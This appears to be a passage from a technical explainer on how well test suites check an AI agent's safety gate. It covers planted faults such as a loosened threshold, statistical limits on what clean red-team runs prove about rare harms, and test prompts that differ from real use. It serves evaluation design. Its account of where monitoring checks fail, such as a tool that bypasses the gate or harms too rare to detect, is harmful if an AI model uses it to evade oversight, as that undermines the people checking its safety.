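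The objection does apply when the team compares suites of different sizes, such as the example suite before and after its repair, which added 15 should-block cases. If the team had instead added 15 typical cases, with scores spread like those of the original 120, it could expect fewer than one to score between 0.70 and 0.72. So the larger fall comes from where the new cases score. The objection is harder to answer for Kahani and Bagherzadeh's four suites, where the number and kind of tests vary together.

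Raising τ by hand reproduces the real fault when the concern is a mistaken setting. How closely the planted fault resembles other failures matters if the team takes a detection as a sign that the suite would catch them too. A new scoring model that lowers every score equally has the same effect as a higher τ, so the suite should also detect that. But a model that underrates only one type of action, or a tool that bypasses the gate, may have no connection to the loosened threshold, so the team has to plant those faults separately.

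### What a clean result shows about rare harms

Once a suite detects small loosenings, a clean run with the original threshold is more convincing, but it can still be weak evidence about rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how weak this evidence is for evaluations that send a model dangerous prompts and count harmful responses.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n prompts is

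(1 − 0.001)ⁿ

A suite of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, has a 59.4% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites that Kaur examined has 2,100. For a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, 299 are enough.

A clean run puts an upper limit on the harm rate. With no harm in 520 prompts, the rate is below 0.57% at 95% confidence. If all 120 should-block cases in the example had passed, and were a random sample of dangerous actions, the same calculation would put the gate's miss rate below about 2.5%. With 135 cases, the limit would be 2.2%. Adding 15 cases therefore hardly changes what the suite can show about rare failures, but it makes the suite much better at detecting a small loosening.

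Related prompts weaken the limit further. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as roughly 274 independent ones.

Kaur calls the most that a single result can change the odds between "this system is risky" and "this system is acceptable" its evidential ceiling. For a clean run, the odds that the system is risky are multiplied by

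[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

where q₁ is the chance that one trial shows harm if the system is risky, and q₀ is the chance if it is acceptable. Suppose the risky rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. A clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds by 0.77, so someone who thought the two equally likely would still put the chance of the risky rate at about 43%.

A larger benchmark helps, but one that better distinguishes risky systems from acceptable ones can help much more. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would produce harm from 90% of risky systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign produced no harm, the result would be as strong evidence that the system is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response, at the low rates above. A campaign that succeeded equally often against both kinds of system would not help tell them apart, even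 if it succeeded 90% of the time.

Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, a system known to have the problem. A copy of the gate with a loosened threshold is one. In the earlier simulation, a rule that required a net loss of five should-block passes registered a detection in 95% of runs with τ at 0.75 and in 5% of runs with τ unchanged. If a later run of the same suite shows no detection, the odds that someone has loosened τ to 0.75 fall by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. A prior chance of 10% would drop to about 0.6%.

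The blatant requests in this suite never reach the gate, so a clean run is equally likely whether or not someone has loosened the threshold τ. The Bayes factor is therefore one, and the team learns nothing about τ from a clean run.

None of these figures carries over to live use unless the test cases resemble what the agent will meet there. A harm could be almost absent from the test cases and common in service, in which case no number of clean runs would reveal it. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the queries. (The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.)

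Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint that assumes harm rates rather than measuring them, but the basic formula has been in use since 1983. For any harm rate below about one in 70,000, a clean run of 100,000 independent prompts can't even halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as high. For harms that may be rarer than this, Kaur advises developers to state that clean runs can't certify safety and to name the other evidence they rely on.
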